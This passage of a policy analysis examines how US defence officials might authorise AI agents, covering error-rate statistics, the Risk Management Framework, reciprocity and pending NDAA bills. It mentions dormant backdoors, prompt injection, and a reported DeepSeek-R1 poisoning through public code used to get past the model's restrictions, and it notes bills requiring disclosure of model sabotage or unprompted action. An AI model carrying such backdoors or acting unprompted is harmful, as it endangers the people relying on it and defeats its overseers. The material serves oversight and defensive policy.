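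Project Griffin, the Army's planned system for responding to intruders, would let administrators set different limits for different responses. The Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a $2.6 million pilot, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. DefenseScoop reported that the Army wanted adjustable confidence thresholds, a full record of every action, an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds.

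These features suit actions that are easy to reverse, such as a temporary firewall block. But a kill switch for pending actions can't stop one that has already finished, and removing a block afterwards doesn't get an urgent message through in time. An attacker might fake an intrusion to make the system cut off friendly units. A cap on the number of simultaneous blocks would limit that damage.

The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence a command needs before giving an agent authority. Suppose an agent proposes 500 ten-minute blocks a day, and reviewers find no mistakes in six days. If later decisions resemble these 3,000, the agent's error rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. That could still mean a wrong block every two days, which the command might accept.

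For a mistake that could cripple a headquarters, the command might want 95 per cent confidence that the agent would make it less than once a year on average. By the same calculation, the agent would have to work under supervision for about three years without making such a mistake, however many decisions it made each day. A backdoor could stay dormant throughout, and the supplier would probably replace the model long before the three years ended.

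## Deciding whether an agent may be used

A commander who needs an agent this month can't wait years for it to build up a clean record, so officials have to approve agents on incomplete evidence. In the US Department of Defense, the main approval is an authorisation to operate, in which a named official formally accepts the remaining risk of running a system on a government network and judges that the system is worth that risk.

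### Who decides and what they can see

The authorising official is usually a senior manager responsible for a network or a group of systems. For the summary agent, this official would receive a security plan, an assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. These documents describe the agent's software and connections well but contain little about how the developer trained the model. The official may also never learn that a targeting team has started to read the summaries.

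The contracting officer sees the price, the supplier's ownership and the terms on updates and data. The officer has the most influence before signing, when the supplier still wants the contract, but may be unable to judge a test report. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, the columnist Joey Gagnard advises procurement officers to reject any vendor whose agent uses "proprietary reasoning" that is hard to audit. Taken literally, this advice would rule out every frontier model. Gagnard also wants the software to log why it chose each action, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong. A log of what the agent searched for, read and sent is more reliable, and the agency can keep that log itself.

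The commander knows what the agent is for, how serious a mistake would be and whether the staff could manage without it. Commanders seldom read the assessor's report, so they may mistake an authorisation for a broader endorsement. Gagnard points out that it is legally unclear whether the developer, the operator or the commander is responsible for an agent's error. He also warns that punishing a commander who ignored an AI system's advice and then lost would teach others to follow such advice blindly.

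Congress sets the rules and the budget but learns about most decisions afterwards, through reports and briefings. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, directs the department to identify at least five efforts that use agents for joint military functions, a list that members presumably did not already have.

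### How the authorisation process works

The department's long-standing process is the Risk Management Framework. In simplified form, it would work like this for the summary agent:

1. The staff and their engineers describe the agent and rate the harm that would follow if someone read, altered or blocked its information.
2. They choose matching security controls from NIST's catalogue and put them in place.
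3. An assessor checks whether the controls work and lists the weaknesses.
4. The authorising official approves the agent, approves it with conditions or refuses.
5. The staff monitor the agent and report significant changes, which may require a new assessment.

In September 2025 the department announced a successor that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. The old framework was evidently still in use in 2026, because the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to standardise it across the services.

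NIST wrote its catalogue of security controls for conventional software. FDD points out that the controls assume an organisation can trace each logged action to a specific user or program, which is difficult when agents create or instruct other agents. In early 2026 NIST was still writing versions of the controls for agents, while agencies were already using agents. An assessor could therefore confirm every required control on the summary agent without trying a prompt injection. FDD wants federal penetration tests to cover prompt injection, misuse of tools and corrupted memory.

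### Where the process strains

An authorisation can last up to three years. If a supplier replaced its model every four months, staff would use nine versions in that time. FDD wants agencies to repeat their tests after every significant update to a model or its configuration. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which updates are significant, and the supplier knows most about what changed.

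The House subcommittee's text, by contrast, would create a framework for putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include adversarial tests, supply-chain assessments and a registry of versions.

Thirty days is long enough for some useful tests. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires 3,000 trials without a failure. If a person needs ten minutes to check each draft, the work takes 500 hours, or about a month for three people. A search for a hidden trigger might find nothing in a month, or even in a year. The more important loss is probably the time in which other users and researchers would have discovered the model's faults.

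Officials can also keep up through continuous authorisation, which means approving the process for building, testing and releasing changes instead of approving each version separately. Gagnard argues that agents require this and tells procurement officers to "buy the pipeline, not the package". Continuous authorisation suits components whose faults automated tests can catch. It is harder to apply to new model weights, because the updated model can pass every automated test and still handle an unfamiliar report differently from the old one.

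Users also build agents after the official has approved the platform. Staff created more than 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil in about five weeks. Reviewing each one for an hour would have taken a single reviewer roughly 50 working years. The practical alternative is to limit what any user-built agent can reach and require a separate review when someone wants to exceed those limits. The House text's registry would track AI systems on shared platforms, but it is unclear whether an agent that one office built in an afternoon would count as a system.

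Finally, agencies reuse one another's approvals, a practice called reciprocity. It saves a great deal of duplicated work, and the House text encourages it. But it also means that one assessor's mistake can spread. Suppose that an assessment has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain fault. If five agencies rely on one assessment, there is a 30 per cent chance that none of them learns of the fault. If all five assess the agent independently and share what they find, the chance is

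0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

or about 0.24 per cent. Real assessors use similar tests and tend to miss similar things, so the benefit would be smaller. Sharing one assessment and spending the time saved on different tests would probably be better than either extreme.

An approval may also not cover how the second agency uses the agent. If the first agency gave the summary agent read-only access and the second lets it write to the database, the original assessment doesn't cover the more dangerous write access.

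### Six questions for the official

The table lists what an official should know before approving an agent, the best evidence for each answer and who has that evidence.

| Question | Best evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the system? | An inventory of the model, software and tools, with versions and hashes | The model developer and the platform company; the agency for its own tools |
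| Who can change it? | Contract terms, a list of administrators and records of past updates | The contracting officer for the terms; the supplier for most of the records |
| What did testers test, and who were they? | Full results for this version, with these tools and settings | The supplier, the department's testers or another agency |
| What can it reach? | The account's actual permissions and the network's rules | The agency |
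| How do staff stop it? | A timed drill | The unit and the people who run the network |
| What replaces it? | A trial period without the agent, or with a reserve model | The unit |

The agency can answer the last three questions mostly from its own records and exercises. It depends on companies for the first three, and they may not know the answers or may not want to give them. An official who gets poor answers from a supplier can partly compensate by insisting on narrow access, a fast way to stop the agent and a working replacement.

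The official should treat test results with particular care, because a supplier's report can be accurate and still not apply to the system the agency would use. The report may cover a model tested without the agency's tools, or with protections that the agency's version lacks. The official should ask for the failures as well as the average score, and find out whether the testers were free to publish or report a bad result.

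Stopping an agent involves closing its account, and staff may also need to cancel requests it has already sent and find everyone who received its drafts. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers, staff should be able to cut its access to their data without the supplier's help.

An agent's replacement is easy to neglect while the agent works well. The House text would order a study of the time and money needed to move GenAI.mil's applications and data between cloud providers. The Senate committee's bill would require an assessment of how using AI affects essential warfighting skills. Those skills matter here because the analysts would have to take over if the summary agent could not be used.

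### The summary agent at two levels of stakes

Suppose the staff first use the agent for a routine morning summary. A few months later, the targeting team starts using the same summaries to decide which vehicles to recommend for a strike. The software has not changed, so the authorisation may still look valid, but an error could now kill people. The table suggests reasonable standards for each use.

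| Question | Routine summary | Support to targeting |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the system? | The supplier's inventory, with any gaps marked | A complete inventory, with no unidentified tools or software |
| Who can change it? | The supplier, if it gives notice | Nobody without the agency's approval |
| What did testers test? | Fifty past nights with known sightings, plus published attacks | Thousands of realistic cases and new attacks, run by people independent of the supplier and the unit, and repeated for each version |
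| What can it reach? | One region's sightings, read-only; drafts go to one analyst | The same, with no connection to the software that passes targets to weapons |
| How do staff stop it? | They disable the account and warn the readers that morning | A duty officer stops it within minutes and recalls its drafts |
| What replaces it? | Analysts read the most urgent reports | Trained analysts who already do the work in parallel |

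In the routine summary, the main worry was a missing sighting. In targeting, it is at least as bad if the agent invents a sighting or describes an ambulance as a missile launcher. People can check for these errors much more easily than for omissions, because they can open the original report and look at the sensor image before recommending a strike. Omissions remain a problem, for example if the agent leaves out a report that civilians have moved into the building.

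FDD recommends that designers begin with the outcomes they can't accept and work backwards to remove every path to them. Here, one such outcome is a strike based on a sighting that nobody verified. The targeting software could reject any recommendation unless a named person had confirmed the original source. This check would work whether the false sighting came from a backdoor, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. FDD acknowledges that the method suits clearly defined scenarios and needs monitoring and human oversight for the rest.

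The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, would make approval depend on the use as well as the system. Its "high-consequence" category covers AI that supports lethal targeting decisions and includes "intelligence fusion", which is roughly what the summary agent does. An under secretary or higher-ranking official would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the application realistically, recorded its known limitations, and arranged for logs, fallback procedures and a way to shut it off. Somebody with the "authority and practical ability" to stop the application would also have to be accountable for it.

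The bill's weak point is a gradual change of use, as in this example. If nobody reports that the targeting team has begun to read the summaries, the under secretary will never receive the request. The agent's software could help by restricting who can open its drafts, so that the targeting team has to ask for access.

### Rules in force and pending

Congress has passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires a department-wide policy on AI security covering tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks. The act also contains the security framework for contractors and the ban on certain Chinese AI. Section 1533 creates a cross-department team to assess AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the team will write a standard assessment for models already in use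 and guidance for evaluating future ones. The group lobbied for the act's security requirements for suppliers, so it had reason to present them favourably.

*Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a May 2026 brief by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, identifies two weaknesses in the contractor framework. The act sets no particular timetable for writing or applying the standards, and the standards cover only companies that supply the department.

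The bill for fiscal year 2027 is unfinished. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after a vote to begin debate in the Senate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By early December, negotiators were close to releasing a compromise, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The provisions described here come from earlier drafts and may not be in the final bill.

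The House bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Under the May text, an incident would include a near miss that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Staff and contractors could report in good faith without punishment. If a fault called for a department-wide response, somebody would have to verify the fix before units kept using the system. This would make reused approvals safer, because units would learn of faults that others had discovered. The same text would give the department a year to update its policy on AI that influences decisions about force, including rules for reapproving a system after its model changes.

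The Senate committee's bill would require security standards for AI agents and a department-wide system for deploying them "at scale and speed". *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a further provision that would stop suppliers from using government data to train commercial models.

A separate Senate bill from October focuses on the suppliers of frontier models already in use. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks want companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any past incidents of sabotage or unprompted action by their models. The companies would have to certify every 90 days that the information is still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security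 incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour.

These reports would help with the first three of the official's questions, which are the hardest to answer from inside an agency. But the threshold would leave out many suppliers. The Army's contract with Ask Sage, for example, is worth at most $49 million, and volunteers who maintain open-source packages have no contract. A company also can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, so a 72-hour deadline would have made little difference to SolarWinds's customers.

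Incident reports also have to reach the official who authorised the affected system and the unit that uses it. Gillibrand's June bill has similar deadlines and would send reports to the contracting officer, the department's chief information officer, Cyber Command and others. It does not list either the authorising official or the unit as a recipient, so somebody would have to pass the warning on.

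Two other proposals would apply beyond defence. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would give NIST a year to write standards for identifying agents and the people behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

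In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence began to replace formal accreditation, its nearest equivalent to an authorisation to operate, with an approach called Secure by Design. The senior person responsible for a programme now manages its security risk throughout its life, whereas an accreditor used to approve the system. This suits a product that changes every few months, but it gives the judgement to someone who wants the programme to succeed. Secure by Design also predates the widespread use of agents. Britain and four allies issued more specific advice on agents in April 2026, but it is not binding.

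### The dispute over pace

Some officials think moving slowly is the greater danger. "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears," Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in October, according to MeriTalk. He argued that hostile actors will use AI whatever rules the United States adopts, so its defenders need the same technology. This is a strong argument for using AI to defend networks, where a slow response helps an intruder. It is weaker for the summary agent, because an enemy's use of AI does not make a person's summary any worse.

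Gillibrand, by contrast, told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", and that the consequences could be catastrophic. The allied agencies are similarly cautious, and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

FDD and the America First Policy Institute both argue that agencies don't have to chobetween adopting agents quickly and securing them. FDD says its recommendations are "not a call to slow adoption". Crovitz and colleagues at the institute argue that security standards would speed up adoption, because fear of poisoned models and hijacked agents is holding agencies back. Both organisations want security conditions in government contracts, agents that have only the access they need, and more testing by the government. They differ mainly in emphasis. FDD concentrates on how agencies authorise and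 test agents, while the institute pays more attention to spies, weak security and poisoned data at the companies that develop the models.

Crovitz and colleagues support their concern about poisoning with a case from 2025. They say a lone researcher planted a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 by altering text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used for training, and then used the backdoor to get past the model's restrictions. If their account is right, an outsider can poison a model far larger than those in the published experiments. The case doesn't show that an outsider could make an agent quietly omit a sighting, and their prediction that hostile states "will succeed" is stronger than the case supports.

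Their claim about adoption is more doubtful for defence. They cite a government statement that security concerns hinder US agencies' use of agents, which may well be true of civilian departments. But GenAI.mil spread quickly, and its users built agents faster than anyone could have reviewed them. Standards might speed up the approval of agents for sensitive work, where officials hesitate for good reason, but they would more likely slow the adoption of ordinary office agents.

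Speed and security also conflict whenever a useful test takes time. Suppose that the summary agent saves the staff four hours a night, and that 60 more nights of testing would have a 5 per cent chance of revealing a serious fault. The delay costs 240 hours of work, so it is worthwhile if the fault would have cost more than

240 ÷ 0.05 = 4,800

hours. For a routine summary that an analyst checks, it might not. For targeting, a single mistaken strike would matter more than any amount of saved staff time. For an agent that defends a network already under attack, the cost of waiting includes the intrusions it would have stopped, and that could exceed the expected harm from a hidden fault.

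An agency can lose less by waiting if it runs the agent alongside its analysts before anyone relies on it. Each morning the staff would compare the agent's summary with the analysts' and investigate the differences. The commander would not get summaries any faster during the trial, but the staff would collect test results from real reports and stay in practice at the work they would have to take back if the agent failed.
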